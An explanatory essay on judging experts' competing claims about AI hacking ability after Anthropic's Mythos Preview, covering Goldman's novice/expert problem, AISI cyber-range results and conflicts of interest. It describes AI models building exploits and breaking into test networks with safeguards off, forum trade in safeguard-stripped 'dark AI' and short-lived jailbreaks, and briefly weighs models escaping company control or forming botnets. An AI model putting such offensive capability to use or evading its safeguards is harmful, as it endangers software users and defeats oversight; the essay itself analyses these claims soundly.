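# How far to trust security researchers on what AI can do in hacking, given their stake in the answer

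## Why outsiders must rely on experts who have something at stake

Security researchers find, exploit, report or fix software flaws professionally, whether in a firm, a laboratory, a university or alone. During 2026 they disagreed in public about how good AI systems had become at this work. The dispute began on 7 April, when the AI company Anthropic announced its language model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, Google and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40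 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

Reactions split at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote the same day that the restriction sounded necessary. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch "very much a PR play". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that things were probably not as bad as the company suggested. Network defenders also disagreed with each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, quoted David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years' experience, who said that defenders already leave many known flaws unfixed, so a machine that finds more changes little. Zach Lewis, the security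 chief at a university in St. Louis, feared that attackers with no coding background could now have an AI agent do the work for them. The investor Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic was holding the model back for safety or because it lacked the computing power to serve it.

These people were not all answering the same question. A launch can be good marketing and the product can also be a real advance. Schneier held both views. He mocked the publicity but granted in the same post that the new models write working exploits without human help.

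### One flaw, from discovery to patch

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. When it sends data over the internet, the receiving computer reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, describes a flaw the model found in this code. The code checked where each reported stretch ended but not where it started, so an attacker could report a start about two billion places away from any real one. At that distance the arithmetic overflows, and the program treats the same number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deletes the only entry in its list, then tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, which crashes the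 machine.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A message that triggers the crash is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. This one only crashes a machine, while others give the attacker control of it. The flaw was a zero-day because OpenBSD's maintainers, the people in charge of the software, hadn't known about it in the 27 years it had been in the code. The maintainers decide whether a reported flaw is real, and they accepted this one and fixed it. Confirmed vulnerabilities commonly get an entry in a public catalogue, and both the entry and its number are called a CVE.

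A scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and filters that people build around a model. For OpenBSD, Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They had it rank the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain one, so that separate copies could start on the most promising. Finally, they asked a fresh copy whether each report was real and interesting. A thousand such runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. This scaffold is simple, but a different one can change the result, so a statement about what "the model" can do usually also describes the scaffold around it.

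### Goldman's problem

A reader who cannot check the OpenBSD code may still want to know whether Anthropic or its critics are nearer the truth. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and the novice has no opinion in the field, or none firm enough to help decide between them. Another expert could judge them by comparing their views with her own.

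Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and must decide which of two eyewitnesses to believe. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman proposed five sources of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts in a similar way.

- **The arguments on offer.** Much of what experts say is esoteric, in Goldman's word: a novice cannot tell whether it is true. She can still watch the exchange. If one side keeps answering and the other keeps leaving points unanswered, that is some sign of better command of the subject, though a practised debater can fake it.
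- **Agreement of other experts.** Numbers help only so far as the experts reached their views with some independence from one another.
- **Appraisals by third parties.** These include degrees, professional credentials and the ratings of people who know the field.
- **Interests and biases.** If one expert has a reason to slant the answer and the rival has none, the rival deserves more trust, other things equal. Goldman notes that this is often among the easier facts for an outsider to learn. It helps less when both sides have interests, and least when a whole field shares one, for instance a habit of overselling results to win funding.
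- **Track record.** Goldman thought this might be the best source of all. In the year 2000 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe can look up. Claims that were out of the novice's reach come within it, and an expert who keeps turning out right has shown that she knows something.

The Mythos case shows how a novice can follow an argument without being able to judge it. Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Schneier and David Lie replied, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that outsiders didn't know how many false alarms the model raised before any filtering, so they couldn't tell whether the published successes were typical. That figure was plainly missing. But the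 Anthropic post also explained that for errors in handling memory, the main kind it described, an automatic tool separates real crashes from imagined ones. This answers part of the complaint, but a novice needs a specialist to tell her how large a part.

### Why knowledge and stake go together

The juror's test was hard to apply to Mythos Preview from the start, because very few people had access to the model and Anthropic had invited those who did.

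Thomas Grundmann argues in *Experts* that an expert has more evidence about a subject than most people, reasons better from that evidence, and is competent enough as a result. When a model's maker has not released it, the decisive evidence comes from running it, so even a brilliant researcher without access lacks the evidence this definition requires. Marcus acknowledged that he had not been able to use the model. Outsiders could not read the results either, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

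Those who had the evidence also had something at stake. Anthropic sells the model. It set aside up to $100 million in free credits for the project and its participants, and once those run out, partners pay $25 for every million tokens, or word fragments, that they feed in and $125 for every million that come out. The partners got an early look at flaws in their own products, and some of them also sell security to others. Among the sceptics, Schneier relied on Aisle, a security company that had recovered some of the same flaws with cheaper public models. Lindner also works for a security firm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has nothing to sell, but much of its usefulness depends on companies giving it access to models before launch. Researchers with no product still have reputations and published opinions to protect.

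The people best able to judge what AI can do in hacking nearly always have a stake in the answer, meaning that they gain or lose something if others believe their claims. This happens for ordinary reasons: tests cost money, people skilled at breaking software are paid for that skill, and responsible people keep details of unfixed flaws quiet. A reader who ignored everyone with a stake would be left with the people who know least. A stake is different from a bias, which is a systematic shift of judgement in one direction. A stake may cause a bias, but how often and how strongly it does so is a question for evidence.

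### The objection that novices cannot do this

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right things to look at but denies that novices can use them to settle an ongoing dispute. He argues that examining any of the sources closely enough requires the expertise that novices lack.

Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but scientists properly depend on each other all the time, and a novice needs knowledge of the particular field to tell healthy deference from herding. Third-party appraisal doesn't remove the difficulty, because the novice must then pick which appraisers to believe. Each camp accuses the other of being biased by its interests, and it takes inside knowledge to see which kind of money corrupts. Well-prepared debaters can outshine real experts. Track records can also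 leave the important question open, as in Levy's example of a car mechanic who fits new brake pads. If they work well, he can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. When experts judge matters outside their own field, philosophers call it epistemic trespassing and discount the verdict. Levy thinks a novice who adjudicates between experts does the same thing and is less equipped to do it.

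He argues that in practice people extend trust they already have, from a university or newspaper they rely on to the experts it endorses. This works well if the original trust is well placed, but carefully checking credentials and funding will not fix trust that is misplaced. He proposes changing people's surroundings so that the signs of trustworthiness better match actual trustworthiness.

Much of this is right, and the brake pads example applies directly here. A maintainer's patch shows that a reported flaw existed, but not that last year's model would have missed it. Still, Levy's argument is strongest for disputes like the one over climate change, which have lasted for decades partly because one side works to prolong them. He grants that some records are easy for outsiders to read, but replies that disputes with such records tend not to persist. The dispute over Mythos was months old,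 and a fair part of it concerned things that outsiders could not check at first but would be able to check on a timetable. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of reports it could not yet release. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and in practice nobody can write a different document to match it afterwards. The company promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of telling the affected party. For a flaw reported on the day of the launch, the deadline was 20 August. A match proves only that the report existed in that form in April, but outsiders need no expertise to interpret it.

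A modest answer to Levy therefore gives up the hope of a neutral standpoint. Readers have to trust somebody, such as maintainers who confirm a bug or a government tester that reports a score, and should be able to say whom. A reader who trusts neither gets little from the exercise. The aim is to decide how confident to be in a particular claim and to know what would change that confidence, not to pick a winner among the experts. Goldman himself claimed not much more than that. He called his conclusion mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom.

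### Where matters stood in late 2026

By the end of the year, some of what people had argued over in April was on record. AISI tested the model that month and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, judged it a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that in the same tests the model could not reliably carry out attacks on hardened networks by itself. In May, Anthropic's researchers were more specific about what had worried them most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete chains of attack, and that this was a main reason for the limited release. In June, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster,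 2026) reported the vulnerabilities that British government departments had found with frontier models, the most capable of the day.

More people also gained the access needed to judge these capabilities firsthand. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals, covering its strongest models and a successor, Mythos 5.1. AISI found that two leading models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

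Then on 1 December AISI published a result that made the limit it had found in April out of date. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The result has serious caveats. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major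 Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI, however, warned against underestimating the result, calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

It is therefore settled that AI systems can find and exploit real flaws, and that they are getting better at it. It is much less clear how far ahead of its rivals any one model is when each has a good scaffold. Nobody has shown publicly how well the December result carries over to a live network defended by a competent team. It is even less clear how much attackers gain from AI. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government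 department, but the fact that attackers used AI does not show how much worse it made the attacks.

### What to check and what to take on trust

It makes sense to check what can be checked directly before asking about anyone's motives, because a confirmed bug is real whoever profits from it. Someone who has never written an exploit can check whether maintainers confirmed a flaw, whether a promised document appeared and matches its hash, and whether a tester with nothing to sell got a similar score, and under what conditions. Bug records are already mixed, with many flaws found in the Firefox browser but only a single minor one in the file-transfer tool curl.

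The remaining claims rest on testimony. They include false-alarm rates inside a company, results on networks whose owners will not publish them, and forecasts of what criminals will do next year. The reader first has to ask exactly what the speaker is claiming and whether they were in a position to know it. Then the reader has to ask what the speaker stands to gain, how much that is likely to have biased their judgement, and how often they have been right before.

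## Pinning down the claim and who is competent to make it

Two speakers at a London conference in 2026 seemed to disagree about AI and hacking, but both can be right. Ben Collier, who studies cybercrime at the University of Edinburgh, said that most people on criminal forums lacked the skills to use AI tools effectively for crime. Adam Beaumont, the interim director of AISI, said that a model had carried out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a skilled person would need 20 hours for the same work. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, Collier represents the optimists and Beaumont the pessimists. Collier was describing what criminals had done with the models they could get, while Beaumont was describing what a model had done on a test network that nobody was defending.

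People use words like "leap" and "hype" both for claims about what a model can do and for claims about its effects. Someone who calls Mythos Preview a leap may mean that it finds more bugs than earlier models, or that companies will soon suffer more break-ins. The first could be true without the second, so it helps to state each claim separately.

### A ladder of claims

Most claims about AI and hacking fall somewhere on a rough scale from a possible bug to more damage in the world. Each level requires its own evidence, and different people have the relevant experience at each.

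| Claim | What would show it | Whose experience bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes possible flaws | Its reports, with a count of the false alarms | Vulnerability researchers |
| The flaws are real | Maintainers reproduce and accept them | Maintainers |
| The model builds working exploits | The exploits run against the real program | Vulnerability researchers who write exploits |
| The model completes a break-in on an undefended test network | Repeated runs on a cyber range | Researchers who break into networks to test them |
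| It does the same against active defenders | Runs in which people watch for the intruder and respond | Incident responders, whom companies call in after a break-in |
| It lets attackers do what they could not do before | Attacks beyond a group's earlier reach, with evidence that AI made the difference | Criminologists and incident responders |
| Harm in the world rises | More or costlier attacks than the earlier trend would give | Criminologists for the past, forecasters for the future |

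Finding a flaw does not guarantee being able to build a working exploit for it. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. They thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps customers' virtual computers apart on a shared server. An attacker could easily use this flaw to crash the server, but the model failed to build an exploit that did more.

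The rung also affects how big the improvement looks. Anthropic's researchers ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program at tier 5. The earlier model, Opus 4.6, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Opus 4.6 never reached tier 5, while Mythos Preview reached it on ten fully patched programs. Mythos Preview would therefore seem a bit more than twice as good to someone counting crashes, but someone counting takeovers would say it could do something new.

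Firefox gave a similar result, according to Anthropic's own figures. The company had sent the browser's maintainers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found, all of them real. But when researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

Attacking a test network is also different from attacking a defended one. AISI wrote in April that its cyber ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model also started with a foothold, and Help Net Security accordingly described the result as an attack on a small, poorly defended system by someone who already had access. AISI's December test falls between the two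 cases, because that network had strong defences but no people watching it.

The ladder is only a guide, since harm can also rise without anyone climbing it in order. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large share of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that many users have not yet patched. Attackers can learn from the patch where the bug was. AI could therefore make attacks worse without finding a new flaw. It could also find thousands of new flaws that maintainers fix before any attacker learns of them.

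### Compared with what, with how much help and at what cost

The same claim can be true when a model is compared with one earlier model and false when it is compared with another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives the common sceptical argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The benchmark scores suggest that Mythos Preview was not far ahead of one rival, but they don't show that either model was close to the models of the previous autumn.

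AISI's trend estimates suggest the opposite. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about harm, but only weak evidence of whether either model can write exploits.

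Even one model's name can cover several versions. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview finished a range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version finished it in six of ten. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. A statement made about "Mythos" in April may therefore be wrong about the newer version.

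The extent of human help is harder to establish. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found almost all of its flaws without any human intervention after the first prompt. But people had chosen the programs and built the scaffold, and contractors checked the reports before maintainers saw them. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is good evidence that a user needs less security training than before. It is weaker evidence for Zach Lewis's fear of attackers with no coding background, because engineers at an AI company know how to code.

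Cost figures need the same care. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, while the whole search cost up to $20,000. As Carlini and colleagues say, the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Anyone who wants such a bug has to pay for the whole search, and a defender also has to pay people to check the findings and repair the code.

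### Why experience helps with some claims more than others

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people do, and who can use this knowledge to answer new questions in it. By this definition, someone can be an expert on exploits and close to a novice on crime.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein mostly studied people who judge well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the paper they wrote together, sets two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that noticeable cues reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had a proper chance to learn those links, through long practice with quick, unambiguous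 feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts fail the first condition, and in a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus in later research that expertise is real but emerges only under identifiable conditions.

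A researcher who writes exploits works with programs that mostly respond the same way to the same input, and she often learns within minutes whether an attempt has worked. After years of this, her hunch that a bug is exploitable deserves a good deal of weight, though a hunch that it isn't deserves somewhat less. A working exploit proves that a bug is exploitable, but a week of failure may only mean that she missed something. The opinion of Carlini and colleagues that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit is of this weaker kind.

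If the same researcher predicts next year's attacks, she is no longer working in that environment. Those attacks depend on what criminals find profitable, how fast companies patch, what the police do and which models are on sale. She will wait a year for feedback, and other causes will make it hard to interpret. Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when a professional has real skill at some parts of the job and little at others, and they think this is the rule in most professions. The speaker may not notice where her skill ends, and her confidence is a poor guide, because people feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak.

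In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, said there was zero chance that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run outside the company's control. His reason was that they need machines that essentially exist only in data centres. Outsiders can check what hardware the models need, but "zero" is a very confident forecast.

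Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. This objection is more useful to a novice than a prediction would be, because anyone can check it by reading Amodei's essay.

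Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions do not rule out a forecast built from data and explicit reasoning. A year is also much shorter than the horizons over which political experts forecast so badly. A speaker's past forecasts are the best check on whether he or she can forecast well. AI poses a particular difficulty because an expert's sense of what models can do comes from the models she has used. If capabilities double in under five months, what she learned about them in the winter may mislead her by the summer, even though her knowledge of software flaws is still good.

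The other professions also have gaps in their knowledge. Maintainers can judge whether a report is correct and how much work it causes, but they learn little about criminals from even a large number of correct reports. Incident responders see real attacks, though only those that somebody noticed, and they often cannot tell what software the intruder used. Criminologists know how offenders earn money and learn their trade, but their evidence takes time to collect, which is a problem when the tools change every few months.

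### Sorting the Reuters report of 20 May

On 20 May 2026, the Reuters journalist AJ Vicens reported that early fears that Mythos could dramatically boost hacking were starting to look overstated. He quoted five people with security experience and described earlier statements by Anthropic and Google. Here are the main statements, sorted by the ladder.

| Speaker | Statement | Claim it concerns |
|---|---|---|
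| Anthropic | Mythos uncovered thousands of vulnerabilities | Finding flaws |
| Anthropic | The consequences of its spread could be severe | Harm |
| Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep | The model is a real technical advance | Technical ability, with no rung named |
| Isaac Evans | What is known about effects in the field does not justify the reaction | Attackers' abilities and harm |
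| Unnamed vulnerability researcher with early access | AI has produced more bugs than people can handle for months or years | Finding flaws, compared with earlier models |
| The same researcher | Mythos finds more with a weaker prompt, which lowers the barrier to entry | Finding flaws with less human help, and possibly attackers' abilities |
| Anthony Grieco, security chief at Cisco | Mythos scans code much faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms | Finding and confirming flaws, with expert help |
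| Anthony Grieco | Getting the most from it takes computing power and a rigorous harness (his word for a scaffold) | Help and cost |
| Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security firm Halcyon | Most threats still don't rely on AI | Harm at present |
| Nick Adam of the financial company State Street | The barrier of computing power and harness will fall quickly | A forecast of who will be able to use such models |
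| Google | A major crime group used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a mass scale | Attackers' abilities |

Several apparent contradictions now disappear. Evans praises the model's technical ability, while his criticism of the reaction to it concerns effects in the field. Kaiser says that most threats don't use AI, which is consistent with Google describing one that did. Google's case also concerns an attack that the group was planning, so it shows that criminals have a new ability but not how much damage followed.

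The unnamed researcher and Anthropic disagree less than the article's headline theme suggests. The researcher says that finding bugs is no longer the hard part and that organisations struggle to validate, prioritise and fix them. Anthropic's own numbers support this. The company had heavily publicised the flaws it found, but nearly all of them were still unpatched in April.

One real disagreement is about what earlier models could do. Vicens writes that comparable capabilities had been available for some time. The unnamed researcher agrees with him about finding bugs, while still calling Mythos an improvement. For writing exploits, Vicens's statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox experiment, and none of the five people Vicens quotes talks directly about that ability. Two days later, Cheng and colleagues called it a "step-change" over previous frontier models. A direct experiment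 should count for more than a general remark about AI and bugs, even though Anthropic ran the experiment. Others can narrow the disagreement by giving older models the same flaws and the same scaffold. Aisle's work with cheaper models mainly concerns finding flaws.

The second disagreement is over what attackers would gain. Vicens reports a view among some security professionals that access to a model like Mythos would not immediately make possible operations that had been out of criminals' reach. The unnamed researcher thinks the barrier to entry has come down, and Anthropic's engineers got their exploits overnight. The two sides could both be partly right, given the word "immediately", because a criminal who has an exploit must still choose victims, get into their networks and turn the break-in into money. But they expect different things from an unskilled attacker with a strong model.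 Settling this requires evidence from people who watch criminals, and most of the people in the article know software or company networks instead. Kaiser knows attackers, but her remark is about the present.

### What criminals were doing with AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, provide the broadest evidence of this kind. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums, for AI-related terms. This gave them 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. They used software to group the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

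Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had turned beginners into hackers. Sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards or retrained for crime, but most of the discussion was requests for free access and complaints that the code did not work. People who claimed to have developed one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. Coding assistants mainly saved time for people who could already program, because users had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. AI did help with spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

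These findings explain how a model could become much better at exploits without changing crime much. Most cybercriminals on these forums use scripts written by others, and running the business is a bigger obstacle than a lack of technical skill. Hughes and colleagues compare laboratory demonstrations of AI hacking to Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of it. Researchers have shown that it works, but criminals have largely ignored it.

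From January 2026, large numbers of forum members took up Anthropic's Claude for ordinary programming, much as legitimate companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and the AI agents discussed on the forums mostly did dull administrative work. *Cybercriminals struggling to adopt AI in their work, research suggests*, a press agency report carried by LBC, says the findings had passed peer review before a conference in June, but that review cannot have covered the data up to July.

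How the researchers chose threads also affects how much to trust them. They asked a language model to pick out discussions of AI-assisted coding. These were a small part of what went on, so the model's selection alone would have been badly misleading, but random samples corrected this. Hughes and colleagues are openly critical of AI hype, which might make a reader wary of a finding that AI has changed little. But they also report that AI companies' safeguards work better than they had expected a critical paper to find: by late 2024, ways around them often lasted only a few days or a week.

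The study's main weakness is that it covers only forums anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups and the larger criminal and state-backed operations. A member who found a profitable method might also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that such secrets usually leak into a market for tools, guides and services, and they found no such market for AI hacking. This argument is reasonable for beginners, who need to buy or borrow their tools, but much weaker for a skilled group that has no reason to sell. The study also provides almost no evidence about Mythos Preview itself, since the main sample ended four months before the announcement and Anthropic did not offer the model to the public.

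Later reports divide along similar lines. In June, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* Kaiser's account of a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. This is compatible with her statement in May that most threats did not rely on AI, because the supply of tools can grow without most attackers using them. It fits less easily with the forum study, which found less discussion of dark AI after early 2024, though it also found more AI-related services on offer in 2026. In August, *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, concluded that AI was not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime. It argued that criminals usually innovate when an old source of income closes, and less often because a new technology has appeared.

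By November, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) was reporting research that found criminals using autonomous AI agents to carry out attack campaigns. That does not refute the forum study, which ended in July and dealt mostly with small-time offenders, but it does mean that "attackers" is too broad a word for this rung. AI could let a beginner break into a company, help a skilled gang attack more companies at once or save a spy agency staff time, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

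## Finding the speaker's stake and which way it pulls

When Schneier called the launch of Mythos Preview a PR play, he was pointing out that Anthropic had something to gain, which is different from saying that its results were wrong. Medicine has the most detailed vocabulary for complaints about what someone stands to gain, because many doctors and researchers have financial ties to companies whose products they prescribe or test.

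### What a conflict of interest is

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine revised the wording in 2009, defining a conflict in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary one.

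The primary interest is whatever a professional owes to the people who rely on her, such as a patient's welfare or sound research. A security researcher who tells the public how good a model is at hacking owes them an accurate answer. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of them are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest. A conflict of interest is the risk of that happening, so it exists whether or not it sways anyone. Someone who says that an Anthropic employee has a conflict of interest is describing the employee's situation, not accusing him of anything.

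Stake, bias, dishonesty and error are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher at an AI company says that 5% of a model's bug reports are false alarms, when the true figure is 15%. Her shares in the company are a stake, which she had before she counted anything. If she unknowingly double-checked only the reports that made the model look bad, she was biased. If she knew the true figure, she was dishonest. If she misread a column in a spreadsheet, she made an error, which could just as easily have made the model look worse. The misconfigured router in AISI's December test helped the models, but a mistake can favour one side without any motive behind it.

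The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* page on conflicts of interest warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than the dishonesty people often suspect, because the biased person doesn't know about it. It can affect how researchers design experiments, collect data and choose which results to present. In hacking research, it could affect which programs they scan, when they stop searching and which exploits they describe in the announcement.

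A conflict between two duties is different from a conflict of interest. The National Academies give the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease. She owes the patient confidentiality, but she also owes other people protection. Anthropic was in a similar position in April, when it owed the public evidence for its claims but also had a duty to its users to keep quiet about unfixed flaws. The secrecy was convenient for Anthropic because outsiders couldn't check its claims, but a company with nothing to sell would have had to keep the same secrets.

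### Whether reputation and belief count

In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled against a lifelong smoker in a case over Imperial Tobacco's cigarettes. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the smoker's experts had worked without pay. The judge thought the paid experts were less biased, because the unpaid ones had devoted their careers to their research.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, tell this story as a warning. They argue that when everything from religious belief to professional training counts as a conflict, conflicts seem unavoidable and nobody deals with the money. They offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict from an ordinary interest:

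- A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for instance by selling shares, but she cannot get rid of her training.
- A conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Industry funding tends to favour the sponsor's product, whereas a scientist who wants glory can seek it on either side of a question.
- A conflict can spread well beyond one person, as when a sponsor pays for and publicises a whole body of research.

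Under these rules, a personal relationship can also be a conflict, since people predictably help their friends. Bero and Grundy also worry about which experts are shut out when committees exclude people for their opinions. They cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, in which every exclusion for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry. None of the excluded experts had supported the product under review.

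Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) argue in *Understanding "interests"* that status and recognition strongly influence behaviour, and note that some writers think they may do so more than money does. They add that these interests are often intertwined with money, as they plainly are in security research, where a well-known name brings clients. They acknowledge that researchers have studied the effects of non-financial interests less than those of money. The National Academies committee counted recognition and advancement as secondary interests, but thought it reasonable for rules to concentrate on money, which is easier to measure and regulate though not necessarily more corrupting.

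Much of this disagreement is about policy on what authors should declare to journals and whom committees should exclude. A reader who is only deciding how far to believe someone excludes nobody, so she has less reason to leave reputation out. But Bero and Grundy's second rule is still useful to her. A researcher's desire for fame doesn't show whether he will exaggerate AI's abilities or play them down. Once he has published an essay calling Mythos Preview hype, though, his reputation depends partly on its being hype, which gives him a reason to play them down. Bero and Grundy would class the essay as an ordinary interest. For judging testimony, it is a stake worth writing down, though usually a smaller one than a large shareholding.

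### Listing the stakes

The search can begin with five questions.

- Who employs the speaker, and does she own part of the company?
- What do she and her employer sell, and to whom?
- Does she advise any other company?
- How did she get access to the model, and what did she agree to in return?
- What has she already said about the subject in public?

For each answer, the reader then asks whether the speaker would benefit more if people believed AI was strong at hacking or weak at it. The reader can often answer the first three questions within minutes from the biography under an article, the company's website and any notice of sponsorship. Contracts for access are harder to see, and the important terms are whether the speaker may publish unfavourable results, whether the laboratory reads them first and whether it can withdraw access afterwards. If nobody will disclose these terms, the reader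 should record the answer as unknown.

It also helps to estimate how serious each stake is. The National Academies committee judged the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. Value is relative to income, so a consulting fee that hardly matters to a large firm may matter a great deal to someone who works alone. Even small gifts can influence people without their noticing. Discretion is the easiest factor to overlook. Someone who chooses the targets, the scaffold and the examples has many more chances to tilt the result than someone who runs a standard test and reports the score.

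Having reviewers check a researcher's claims reduces the danger of bias, provided the reviewers are independent and have no conflicts of their own. The contractors who largely agreed with the model's severity ratings were working for Anthropic. Outside maintainers who accept a bug report are a better check, because they have no obvious reason to want more bugs in their own software.

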